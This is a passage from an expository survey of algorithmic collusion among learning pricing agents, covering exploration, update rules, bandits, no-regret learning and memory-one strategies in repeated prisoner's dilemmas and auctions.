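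A higher discount factor therefore delays competition by both lengthening the walk and strengthening the inflation. The delay grows faster than exponentially, which helps explain why simulations with patient, memoryless learners so often end at high prices. For learners without memory, a high discount factor mainly makes errors last longer.

The learning rate has a less regular effect. At a discount factor of 0.5 or 0.25, lowering it always delays competition. At 0.75, lowering it first delays competition, then brings it forward sharply, then delays it again. This happens because a lower learning rate lengthens the walk but also weakens the inflation. Once the rate is low enough, the drift turns positive, and the time needed drops from exponential in L to roughly proportional to L. Below that point, only the lengthening matters, so competition is delayed again. Raising the learning rate can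 therefore bring competition sooner or later, depending on the starting point.

The kind of exploration makes a larger difference. Xu and Zhao also simulated sellers that experiment only with prices that would raise their current profit, that try only the best reply, or that don't experiment at all. If at least one of the two sellers never tried unprofitable prices, the drift stayed positive and competition arrived within a manageable time. This supports the view of Abada and his co-authors that better exploration removes seeming collusion, and shows that improving one seller can be enough. But such a seller must already know which untried prices would be profitable.

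The same result fits simulations by Lambin, one of Abada's co-authors, in which a new firm enters a market. The newcomer explores heavily while the incumbent has finished exploring, so only one of them is inflating its estimates, and the two end up at the competitive price.

Auctions show how large the delays can be. The winner pays the other bidder's bid in a second-price auction and its own bid in a first-price auction. In this model, both formats have the same competitive equilibrium, in which both bidders bid high. Xu and Zhao move gradually from the second-price format to the first-price one. Even when every experiment is a best reply, the time to reach the equilibrium rises from about 1/ε rounds to more than 10,000/ε, where ε is the exploration rate. At a rate of 0.00001, that is over a billion rounds, or about 32 years at one auction per second. It takes far longer still if bidders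 experiment with higher bids at random. Earlier simulations by Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz had found low bids in first-price auctions and competitive bids in second-price ones. On Xu and Zhao's account, the two formats differ only in how quickly bidders reach the competitive equilibrium.

### A check of the exploration threshold

Xu and Zhao then returned to the pool game to test Banchio and Mantegazza's predictions. According to the averaged equations, less exploration should lead to more cooperation and at more values of the growth factor g. At an exploration rate of 0.00001, cooperation should be possible for almost every g above 1.

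The simulations showed the opposite for moderate values of g. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 lowered cooperation wherever g was at most 1.6. At the lower rate, cooperation appeared only when g was about 1.6 or higher. Each learner still made about 10,000 random picks, because the runs at the lower rate lasted a billion rounds instead of 100,000.

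This is partly because learners can fall into mutual defection through one experiment at a time, but getting out depends on both experimenting in the same round. When the exploration rate is 0.1, two learners that usually defect both cooperate by chance about once in 400 rounds. At 0.00001, they do so about once in 40 billion rounds, which is much longer than the simulation. So learners that explore a lot can get out of mutual defection, but those that explore very little hardly ever do.

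The averaged equations keep identical learners identical, so they miss that actual learners can drift apart until both defect. The size of the updates is not the only problem, because cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 at the low exploration rate did not bring the simulations closer to the theory. Cooperation then appeared only from about g = 1.8. The discount factor also mattered, although it plays no role in the averaged prediction. At an exploration rate of 0.1, cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially lowered cooperation for g up to 1.6.

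In still longer runs with the lower learning rate, the learners ended in mutual defection even at g = 1.87. At that value, defecting against a cooperator earns 3.87, compared with 3.74 for cooperating. The shift to defection is slow because the gain is so small, and a barely profitable experiment inflates estimates much as an unprofitable one does.

These tests contradict the idea that cooperation grows steadily as exploration falls. For moderate g, cooperation can be rare at very low exploration rates, more common at 0.1, and, according to the averaged equations, impossible above the threshold. The tests don't refute the threshold as an upper limit, because both exploration rates lie well below it for most values of g.

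### Exploration guided by the estimates

All of these learners explore by choosing among their actions at random, whereas softmax learners seldom try an action that looks very bad.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, approximate two softmax learners by smooth equations. Let x be the probability that a learner takes the first of its two actions, D the average payoff of that action minus the average payoff of the other, and T the temperature. With time suitably scaled,

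rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × [D − T × ln(x/(1 − x))]

The payoff difference D pushes the learner toward the better action, while the term with T pulls it back toward choosing both equally often. x stops changing when x = 1/(1 + e^(−D/T)). When this holds for both learners, they are in what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, where players choose better actions more often but not always. Kianercy and Galstyan found that, in these equations, two learners with two actions each always converge to such an equilibrium if both explore.

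The number of such points can depend on the temperature T. Suppose two learners each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the rival plays A with probability y, then D = y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1. Playing both actions half of the time is always a resting point. If the rival instead plays A with probability 1/2 + d, where d is small and positive, the learner's softmax response is to play A with probability of about 1/2 + d/(2T). When T is below 0.5, d/(2T) is larger than d, so the learners amplify each other's shift toward A until they mostly play the same action. When T is above 0.5, any such shift dies out.

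| Temperature | Probability of the favoured action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 0.40 | 86% | 0.75 |
| 0.49 | 62% | 0.53 |
| 0.50 or higher | 50% (no favourite) | 0.50 |

Below 0.5, there are two coordinated outcomes, one for each action, and the starting point determines which one occurs. At 0.5, they merge into random play. Mathematicians call such a change in the number or stability of resting points a bifurcation.

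Coordination fades gradually here, but it can also collapse. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) uses a stag hunt, in which two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or hunt alone. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1.5 if both hunt alone. If only one cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 2. Cooperating together and hunting separately are both Nash equilibria, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation is risky. Against a partner who chooses at random, cooperating earns 1.5 on average, compared with 1.75 for hunting alone.

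In Kianercy and Galstyan's equations, the cooperative resting point disappears when the learners' shared temperature exceeds about 0.36. Each hunter cooperates about 82 percent of the time just below that threshold, but the share falls toward 2 percent just above it. Lowering the temperature again doesn't restore cooperation, because the hunters are now near the other equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras show that a temporary increase in exploration, even by one hunter, can thus permanently halve both hunters' payoffs.

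In another of their games, the safer equilibrium is also better for both players, and the same burst of exploration moves them from the worse outcome to the better. They prove that, depending on the structure of the game, exploration can either multiply or divide the players' final payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor.

In the prisoner's dilemma the smooth equations have only one resting point at any temperature, and it attracts every path from inside the range of probabilities. In the pool game defection always earns 2 − g more, so at g = 1.8 each learner cooperates with probability

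1/(1 + e^(0.2/T))

The cooperation rate is about 2 percent at a temperature of 0.05, 12 percent at 0.1, 27 percent at 0.2 and 45 percent at 1, and it never reaches one half. The average payoff rises with it, from 2.03 to 2.72, compared with 2 for mutual defection. More exploration therefore produces more cooperation and a payoff that is supra-competitive by the definition used so far, but only because the learners choose the worse action more often by chance. A study that found higher profits among softmax learners at higher temperatures would have to rule out this effect before treating the profits as a sign of collusion.

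### When the smooth equations fail

The smooth softmax equations assume that each learner updates both of its estimates at the same speed. But ordinary Q-learning updates only the action just taken, as Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) explain in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*. The equations therefore describe a modified learner, such as one that takes larger steps for actions it seldom chooses. In the pool game, unequal updating made spontaneous coupling possible, so the equations leave out the mechanism most likely to produce cooperation.

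Goll and colleagues compared the equations with actual Q-learning in a dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. They set the temperature at 1, the learning rate at 0.01 and the discount factor at 0.8. The equations predict that both learners will settle within a few hundred rounds at a cooperation probability of about 23 percent. In one simulated run, the learners instead cooperated for about two million rounds before cooperation broke down, and they eventually began to oscillate without settling.

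They describe the cooperative phase as metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but is not an equilibrium. It occurred when the learners' starting estimates were low but not when they were high, whereas under uniform exploration high estimates had favoured cooperation. Their equations, which include the different update speeds, reproduce both the long cooperation and the oscillations. At a temperature of 1, the resting point becomes unstable when the discount factor exceeds about 0.75.

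Xu and Zhao's theorem rules out mutual cooperation being stochastically stable under uniform exploration. However, they report that Dolgopolov, who set the discount factor at zero, found that it can be stochastically stable under softmax exploration. The results differ because softmax learners try some inferior actions more often than others.

In the pool game with g = 1.8, a discount factor of zero, a learning rate of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1, each learner in the Nash state values defection at 2 and cooperation at 1.8. Because the gap is small, each cooperates about 12 percent of the time, and both cooperate in the same round about once every 70 rounds. One such round raises each learner's estimate for cooperation to 2.16, above its estimate for defection, and the learners can begin to cooperate.

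Now suppose the learners have settled on cooperation and value it at 3.6, while their estimate for defection is still 2. The gap is now 1.6, eight times as large. Each learner tries defection only about once in nine million rounds, and a single try raises the estimate only to 2.36. Two simultaneous experiments away from defection are therefore far more likely than one experiment away from cooperation. Under uniform exploration, which ignores the size of the gap, the single experiment would be more likely.

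The imbalance grows exponentially as the temperature falls. The learning rate matters together with the payoffs because the full calculation must also include the later experiments on each route.

This result is consistent with the metastability that Goll and his co-authors found, because they held the temperature at 1, where learners still try defection regularly. In the smooth equations, cooperation vanishes as exploration does. But with actual Q-learning, low temperatures can preserve cooperation, because learners almost never revise a bad estimate of defection. Spending fewer rounds on actions with low estimates looks more efficient, but it can keep learners from finding a profitable deviation.

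Exploration can also support cooperation without such errors if past actions affect future payoffs. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a dilemma in which players' actions change the state of a shared environment. The learners receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which works much like a temperature. They update their estimates much faster than their behaviour, so the estimates stay accurate.

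Without enough exploration, learners can develop a strong preference for defection that keeps the environment in poor condition. Moderate exploration weakens that preference and helps preserve the environment, which makes cooperation more valuable to players who care enough about the future. At an intermediate level of exploration, the learners can reach cooperation from every starting point. But these learners observe the state of the environment, which depends on their past actions, so they aren't memoryless in the sense used here.

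## Sellers that know more, or less, about the prices they did not charge

Trying prices at random is a slow and costly way to find out what another price would earn. A seller that understands its demand and sees its rival's price can calculate this instead. In this sense, a more sophisticated learner has better information about the actions it didn't take, whatever its exploration rate.

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulated the same market with and without this information. Two sellers offer an identical product that costs 2 to make. Each round, customers buy one unit from the cheaper seller if the price is no more than 10, and the sellers split the sale if they tie. A monopolist would charge 10. Each seller chooses from 100 prices, and there is a Nash equilibrium at each of the two lowest prices above cost, 2.03 and 2.13.

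The learners have no memory, a discount factor of zero and a learning rate of 0.1. They always charge the price with the highest estimated profit. All estimates start at random values between 10 and 20, above any possible profit, so the learners try many prices before they settle.

Asynchronous learners, which are ordinary Q-learners, update their value estimate only for the price they charged. In 100 runs they never settled below 5.06, and the median price was 8.34. Synchronous learners, which update their estimates for every price each round, reached 2.13 in all 100 runs. They settled in about 105 rounds, while some asynchronous pairs took about 4,600.

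The asynchronous pairs got stuck at a shared price, as Xu and Zhao's learners do when they never explore. At 8.34 each seller earns 3.17. Undercutting by one step would earn about 6.2, but the seller's estimate for that lower price is already below 3.17, typically because the rival was charging even less when the seller tried it. Sellers can get stuck at high prices first because the learners keep lowering whichever estimate is highest, so all the estimates fall roughly together. A shared price of 10 earns each seller 4, so it can hold them once their other estimates fall below 4. A shared price of 5 earns 1.5, so the other estimates would have to fall below 1.5 first.

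Synchronous learners can't get stuck in this way. Asker and colleagues prove that such learners can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. While prices stay the same, a seller's estimate for each price approaches what that price would earn against the rival's current price. If another price would earn more, its estimate eventually becomes the highest and the seller switches to it.

### Partial knowledge against random experiments

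In practice, a seller may not know its demand well enough for exact calculations. Asker and colleagues therefore tried two less demanding remedies. In the first, asynchronous learners experimented at random for 10,000 rounds, at a declining rate, and then stopped. In the second, the learners used the fact that lowering a price never reduces the quantity sold, and did not experiment at random.

This fact lets a seller correct some of its estimates for prices it did not charge. If it charges 6 and sells nothing, it would have sold nothing at 7 either, so it lowers its estimate for 7. If it sells a unit at 6, it would also have sold one at 5 and earned 3, so it raises its estimate for 5 if that estimate is below 3.

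| Sellers | Price at which they settled |
|---|---|
| Asynchronous, no random experiments | 8.34 (median) |
| Asynchronous, exploration rate falling to 0.01% | 8.03 (median) |
| Asynchronous, exploration rate falling to 10% | 6.27 (median) |
| Asynchronous, exploration rate falling to 40% | 4.15 (median) |
| Asynchronous, knowing that demand slopes downward | 2.03 to 3.84 (all runs) |
| Synchronous | 2.13 (all runs) |

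Some runs ended at the monopoly price even with the heaviest experimentation, where sellers tried every price at least 48 times. Giving sellers one basic fact about demand lowered prices more than this experimentation did, and the sellers settled at least ten times faster. The effect was weaker with logit demand, where undercutting a rival doesn't win the whole market.

Prices above the competitive level were also less common with more sellers. With three asynchronous sellers, the median price was 2.84, and 71.5 percent of runs ended above the competitive prices. That share fell to 12.1 percent with five sellers and to almost zero with ten.

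### Why equal updating leads to competition

Spontaneous coupling, the cycle that keeps two memoryless learners cooperating, depends on each learner revising its estimates at unequal speeds. Synchronous updating removes this inequality. Let D be a learner's estimate for defection minus its estimate for cooperation. When a memoryless Q-learner updates both estimates in the same round, each update contains the same term for the future, δ × (highest Q). The two terms cancel, which leaves

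new D = (1 − α) × D + α × (payoff of defecting − payoff of cooperating)

with both payoffs calculated against the rival's actual move. In a prisoner's dilemma the last bracket is always positive. D therefore becomes positive sooner or later and stays positive, whatever the rival does. In the pool game it approaches 2 − g.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove a more general version for their averaged equations. In games where every player has a dominant strategy, a learner from their broad class learns its dominant strategy if it updates all its actions at the same speed, regardless of how many opponents it has and which algorithms they use (Theorem 3). If the dominant strategy sometimes only ties with another action, the opponents must also keep trying all their actions. A learner can achieve equal speeds by calculating what each action would have earned (Corollary 2).

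Markets with many prices usually have no dominant strategy, because the best price depends on the rival's. Theorem 4 covers some of these markets if all sellers update equally and explore only a little. It removes every action that does worse than some other action whatever the rival does, then repeats the test on the actions that remain. The learners end up favouring only actions that survive. Banchio and Mantegazza conclude that synchronous learners in the 100-price market will settle on 2.03 or 2.13, as they did in the simulations.

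They also work through a market with only two prices, 0.5 and 2. Production costs nothing, and customers buy 3 minus the lower price. If both sellers charge 2, they sell one unit between them and earn 1 each. If both charge 0.5, they sell 2.5 units between them and earn 0.625 each. If only one charges 0.5, it sells all 2.5 units and earns 1.25.

| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
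| Seller charges 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.25 |
| Seller charges 0.5 | 1.25, 0 | 0.625, 0.625 |

Suppose both sellers estimate that charging 2 earns 0.9 and charging 0.5 earns 0.8, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of zero. Under asynchronous updating, each seller updates only its estimate for the price it charged. Both charge 2 and earn 1, so their estimate for 2 rises toward 1. Their estimate for 0.5 stays at 0.8 forever, although undercutting the other seller would earn 1.25.

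Under synchronous updating, the estimate for a price of 2 rises to 0.91 in the first round, and the estimate for 0.5 rises faster, to 0.845. After four rounds the estimates are about 0.934 for 2 and about 0.955 for 0.5, so both sellers switch to 0.5. Each can now calculate that charging 2 against a rival at 0.5 would earn nothing, so the estimate for 2 falls toward zero. The estimate for 0.5 settles at 0.625, and the sellers never return to 2.

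Asynchronous sellers that start with the same estimates end up charging 0.5 only if their initial estimate for price 2 is below both 0.625 and their estimate for price 0.5. If their initial estimate for 2 is any higher, they end up charging 2, because the estimate for 0.5 falls to 0.625 when both charge that price, while nothing permanently lowers the estimate for 2 below 1. Synchronous sellers end up charging 0.5 from every starting point.

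The information can also come from whoever runs the auction, rather than from the seller's own model of demand. After its display-advertising auctions, Google tells bidders the minimum bid that would have won, from which they can work out what any other bid would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the designer of any auction or similar mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy can give learners enough feedback to discover that strategy. The designer has to reveal only the outcomes and prices that each participant could have obtained, not every bid.

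### When synchronous sellers remember and look ahead

The cancellation in the formula for D requires that today's price does not affect the seller's situation tomorrow. This condition holds for memoryless learners at any discount factor, but not for learners that remember the last round.

Asker and colleagues gave both kinds of learner a memory of the last pair of prices and a discount factor of 0.95, and had them choose from 25 prices instead of 100. The median price was 6.25 for synchronous learners and 10, the monopoly price, for asynchronous ones. The highest Nash price was about 2.5.

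The synchronous sellers still calculate correctly what an undercut would earn in the current round. But they also need to know the value of the situation that follows, which they can learn only by being in it. At a shared price of 6.25, each seller earns about 2.1 per round, which is worth 42.5 in the long run. Undercutting to the next price, 5.84, would earn 3.84 for one round. The seller stays at 6.25 if it values the situation after an undercut at less than about 40.7, only 4 percent below 42.5. It may hold that lower value because the rival really does punish undercutting, or because it never corrected an estimate from early rounds.

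Random experiments lowered the median price for synchronous sellers to 4.59, and adding a third seller lowered it to 3.34. For asynchronous sellers, most of the price increase didn't depend on looking ahead. Their median price was 8.75 when they remembered the last prices but had a discount factor of zero, so they had no reason to avoid future punishment.

### Matched experiments

Many firms that test prices use simpler programs called multi-armed bandits, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A bandit records the average payoff of each price it has charged. It does not account for its rivals or for how its current price affects future payoffs.

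A widely used type is the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. In its basic form, it charges the price with the highest value of

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the current round and n is the number of times it has charged that price. The second term is a bonus for prices with little evidence. UCB therefore explores without any randomness, except to break ties.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, simulated two sellers that used a refined version of UCB. Each seller has no costs and sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q units when it charges p and its rival charges q. The Nash price is 0.4 and the monopoly price is 0.8. The economists added random noise to the profit each seller observed and varied the amount of noise. They ran each setting 500 times, with two million rounds per run.

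| Largest random error in observed profit | Median price | Runs in which the two prices were within a cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

The profit at the Nash price is only 0.144, so the noise in the first row hides nearly all the information in the profit data. Cleaner data led to higher prices. Better information lowered prices in the 100-price market, but that information was about prices a seller had not charged. Here, cleaner data makes a seller more certain about the prices it did charge, without correcting for what the rival was charging at the time.

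In this market, if the rival's price stays at 0.4, each increase of 0.1 in a seller's own price reduces its sales by 0.09 units. If the rival's price always moves with the seller's price p, sales are 0.48 − 0.3p, and the same increase reduces them by only 0.03 units. A seller that believed its sales always followed this formula would charge 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.8, which is the monopoly price. It would be wrong about the effect of changing its price alone, but its data would contain no such changes.

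UCB programs can produce this match without communicating. Hansen and colleagues prove that two UCB sellers with two prices and no noise match each other's price from the third round on, and that the share of rounds with the low price shrinks to zero. For example, in the table with prices 0.5 and 2, suppose one seller starts with 2 and the other with 0.5. UCB tries each price once before repeating any, so they swap prices in the second round. Each has then earned 0 from price 2 and 1.25 from price 0.5.

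Because the two records are identical, both programs make the same choice in round three, earn the same profit and again have identical records. The same happens in every later round, so neither seller undercuts the other again. Each seller earns 1 in a joint round at price 2 and 0.625 in a joint round at price 0.5. After four joint rounds at each price, the average profit is 0.80 for price 2 and 0.75 for price 0.5, and the gap keeps growing.

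Noise makes the sellers' records differ, so they no longer experiment at the same times. Random exploration also makes them experiment at different times. When Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with programs that picked a random price in 1 percent of rounds, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

They also looked for the pattern in the prices of 830 best-selling products on Amazon. The prices of the top two sellers tended to be either almost uncorrelated or almost perfectly correlated. The correlation was stronger for products with steadier demand, judged by how regularly new reviews appeared. The top two sellers of these products also charged more relative to other sellers. This fits the simulations but is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the data don't show which sellers used learning programs or what their costs were.

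### Random and deterministic bandits

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Connor Douglas, Foster Provost and Arun Sundararajan ask which bandits end up this way in a prisoner's dilemma. They measure how often the two learners' actions match. In the two-price table, let h be the share of a seller's rounds at price 2 in which the rival also charged 2, and let l be the corresponding share for price 0.5. Price 2 then earned h on average, and price 0.5 earned 1.25 − 0.625l. The high price looks better if

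h + 0.625l > 1.25

If the sellers choose independently, with fixed probabilities, h is the probability that the rival charges 2 and l is the probability that it charges 0.5. These add up to 1, so the left side can't exceed 1 and the low price always looks better. If the sellers always match, h and l are both 1 and the left side is 1.625. Douglas and his co-authors prove more generally that, without a positive correlation between the sellers' actions, the high price never looks better, whatever the payoffs of the dilemma.

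The paper counts a pair of learners as colluding if, from some round on, both always rate the high price above the low one. By this definition, bandits with a constant exploration rate never collude in the long run. Neither do any other bandits that keep a minimum probability for every action, provided those probabilities settle to fixed values. This second condition matters because the paper constructs an example of learners that stay random permanently but don't settle, and they may collude.

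This doesn't contradict the cooperation that Banchio and Mantegazza found at constant exploration rates. Their learners keep defecting occasionally, so they would fail this test for collusion however much they cooperated. They also give recent rounds a fixed weight, which lets both switch back within a round or two. A bandit weights all past rounds equally, so its estimates change more and more slowly, and a learner that switches first probably has more time to discover what it earns by acting alone.

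Bandits whose exploration ends or fades can either collude or compete. The simplest kind chooses at random for a set number of rounds and then commits to the action with the higher average payoff. The probability of collusion falls exponentially with the number of random rounds. With the payoffs in the two-price table, an approximation by Douglas and his co-authors implies that ten extra random rounds reduce that probability by about three quarters.

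If exploration fades gradually, exploring for longer may not help. At first the sellers choose almost independently, so the low price looks better and both increasingly charge it. Each still tries the high price at random, and its rival matches about half of these tries early on, almost none later, and roughly a quarter overall. To the sellers, the high price therefore seems worth about a quarter of what it earns when both charge it. If joint low pricing earns less than that, both eventually turn to the high price. In the two-price table, joint low pricing earns 0.625, well above 0.25, so competition is likely to last. Where competition is harsher, an early price war can cause later collusion, which an observer who stopped watching after the price war would miss.

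Identical deterministic bandits always end up colluding, because once their records match, they always experiment at the same time, as the UCB sellers did. This still holds when UCB breaks ties at random, for suitable settings of its exploration bonus. Collusion is less certain when the learners differ more. When two UCB learners had different exploration bonuses, 41 percent of about 73,000 simulated games ended in collusion. When one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38 percent did. Small changes in the payoffs or settings could reverse the outcome, so knowing that two firms use UCB would not be enough to predict their prices.

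### Low regret and high prices

Engineers often judge such programs by their regret, which is the profit the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices, minus the profit the program earned. If both sellers in the two-price table charge 2 for 100 rounds, each earns 100. Charging 0.5 throughout would have earned either seller 125, so each has a regret of 25. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero over time.

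By this standard, permanent random exploration is a poor design even without a rival, because the seller keeps charging inferior prices in a constant share of rounds. UCB avoids this, but its guarantee assumes that each price has a fixed distribution of payoffs, which is false when the rival is also learning. In Hansen and colleagues' market with the least noise, the UCB sellers earned 81 percent of what the best price would have earned against their rival's actual prices.

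Stronger algorithms keep regret low against any sequence of rival prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies them in a market where the cheaper seller takes all demand, production is free and prices run from 1/k to 1 in steps of 1/k. The competitive price is at most 2/k, which is close to zero when the steps are small. The paper proves that prices become competitive if both sellers use a common type of no-regret algorithm that rarely picks prices with poor past results. This supports the idea that better learners compete, as long as both sellers use this type of algorithm.

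Now suppose only one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, while the other charges a random price between 0 and 1 each round, regardless of what happens. With very small price steps, the learner wins with probability 1 − p when it charges p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. Its best price is 0.5, which earns it 0.25 per round. The random seller then wins when its price is below 0.5, which happens in half the rounds. Its average price in those rounds is 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per round overall. Customers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, even though the learner has almost no regret.

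A rival that chooses its random prices well can do much better. Suppose it charges more than p with probability 1/(ep) for every p between 1/e and 1, where e is about 2.718. The learner then earns p × 1/(ep), or about 0.37, at any price in this range. A tiny adjustment to the probabilities makes 1, the top of the range, the learner's best choice. The rival undercuts the learner in about 63 percent of rounds and also earns about 0.37 per round. Customers pay about 0.74 on average, compared with a monopoly price of 1. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figures numerically for markets with up to 200 prices.

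The learner shares in the profit because of its no-regret guarantee. If the rival earns a share c of the monopoly profit on average, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a share c/2 of the rounds. The learner could then have earned at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2, so its guarantee means it earns at least about that much. This holds for any rival strategy, so both sellers earn a substantial part of the monopoly profit whenever the rival does at least as well as it would by pricing randomly.

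Neither seller has to be making a mistake. A stricter guarantee, no swap regret, means that the learner also couldn't have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a learner is approximately in equilibrium with a rival that draws its prices at random from a suitable fixed distribution, so neither could gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm.

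No profitable deviation exists in this equilibrium, so its high prices are not seeming collusion. No reward-punishment strategy supports them either, because the rival's prices never respond to the learner's. The rival doesn't undercut more often because the learner responds to its prices. If the rival always charged just below the learner's price, it would earn almost 1 per round for a while, but the learner would then lower its price. The rival therefore has a large regret when measured against the learner's past prices, even though it is pricing almost optimally.

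Better learning does not by itself lead to competitive prices, because low regret means only that a seller has replied well to the prices it faced. If the rival's prices are often high, a good reply can also be high. Prices become competitive only if the rival also treats the learner's prices as given and undercuts them. A rival that anticipates how the learner will respond has a reason not to undercut.

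## Learners that remember the last round

A learner that remembers the last round can respond to a defection. In this section, sophistication means having that one round of memory. Exploration and noise affect whether learners find a strategy that punishes defection and whether they keep it.

The last round of a prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes: both players cooperated, only the learner did, only its rival did, or neither did. For each outcome, the learner keeps one estimate of the value of cooperating next and one of the value of defecting, eight in all. Its strategy is to take whichever action it rates higher after each outcome. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible strategies, so a pair of learners can combine them in 16 × 16 = 256 ways.

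### Three equilibria

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, went through all sixteen strategies to find those that are the best reply to themselves. Such a strategy must prescribe the better action after every outcome, even one that two players following it would never produce, because a learner has estimates for those outcomes too. Apart from special cases where the payoffs and the discount factor happen to match exactly, only three strategies pass:

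| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Only one cooperated | defect | defect | defect |
| Both defected | defect | defect | cooperate |

A player who follows win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last action if the payoff was good and otherwise switches. The payoff is good when the rival cooperated.

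Each player earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. An example is T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0.

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this game, isn't a best reply to itself. Suppose Alice has just defected while Bob cooperated. If both follow tit-for-tat, they now take turns defecting and average 0.5 per round. Alice would do better to cooperate twice in a row if she is patient, since both then cooperate and earn 0.8 per round, or to defect every time if she is impatient.

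### One defection, round by round

Now suppose that both follow win-stay lose-shift and have been cooperating, and Alice defects once.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice earns | Alice would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In round 3, Bob switches to defection because his payoff was bad, while Alice repeats the action that paid well. Both then do badly, so both switch back. Alice gains 0.2 in round 2 and loses 0.7 in round 3. With discount factor δ, the defection doesn't pay if 0.7δ is greater than 0.2, so δ must exceed 0.29. In general, the condition is

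δ > (T − R)/(R − P)

If Alice defects in every round instead, her payoff alternates between 1 and 0.1, and defecting is unprofitable under the same condition. The one-round punishment in the two-price table, which worked at discount factors above one half, was the same strategy as win-stay lose-shift. It is a reward-punishment strategy by the definition used so far, so the cooperation it supports isn't seeming collusion.

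One round of punishment doesn't always deter defection. In the pool game, the loss from a round of mutual defection exceeds the gain from defecting only if the growth factor g is above 4/3. Below that, win-stay lose-shift isn't an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

Grim trigger needs less patience, a discount factor of only 0.22 in the example, because its punishment doesn't end by itself. But that lasting punishment makes it a poor strategy for learners that explore. At an exploration rate of 0.1, each learner takes its lower-rated action in 5 percent of rounds, so two learners that follow grim trigger cooperate for about ten rounds before one defects by accident. Cooperation resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes about 400 rounds. As a result, both cooperate in only 2.5 percent of rounds. With win-stay lose-shift, both cooperate in 82 percent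 of rounds, because most accidents interrupt cooperation for only two rounds.

Geng and colleagues found that grim trigger also becomes unstable when learners are very patient and explore little. After mutual defection, a patient learner does better to keep cooperating until its rival cooperates by accident, so grim trigger is no longer the best reply to itself. In the example with an exploration rate of 0.1, this happens at discount factors above about 0.8.

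A longer memory makes other strategies possible, but these can require more patience. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) describes a delayed form of win-stay lose-shift that responds to the round before last. Punishment comes one round later, so the square of the discount factor, δ², must exceed (T − R)/(R − P). In the example, this raises the required discount factor from 0.29 to 0.53.

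### A route out of defection

Always defecting is an equilibrium at every discount factor, so learners that start out doing it might never stop. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove that they can stop if the right starting estimates are optimistic. The proof is for self-play, in which both players choose actions from one shared table of estimates.

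The paper illustrates the proof with the pool game at g = 1.8, a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1. Mutual defection forever is then worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, and mutual cooperation forever is worth 9. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 6.5.

Without exploration, the conditions are as follows. The players start by defecting after every outcome, and the last round was mutual defection. Their estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is between 5 and 6.5. Their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is between 6.5 and 9 and is higher than their estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

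These starting estimates meet the conditions:

| Last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 7 |
| Both cooperated | 8 | 8.5 |

At first both players defect and earn 2 per round, so their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 toward 5. After 17 rounds it is below 6, and they begin to cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Bertrand and his co-authors call this strategy lose-shift.

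The players now defect after mutual cooperation every second round and earn only 2. After two such rounds, their estimate for defecting has fallen from 8.5 to just below 8, and they start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too. They reach win-stay lose-shift in 21 rounds and stay there, because their estimate for cooperating rises toward 9 while the one for defecting no longer changes.

The result depends on the starting values at each step. The players would have defected forever if the value that started at 6 had started below 5, and they would have kept alternating if the one that started at 8 had started below 6.5.

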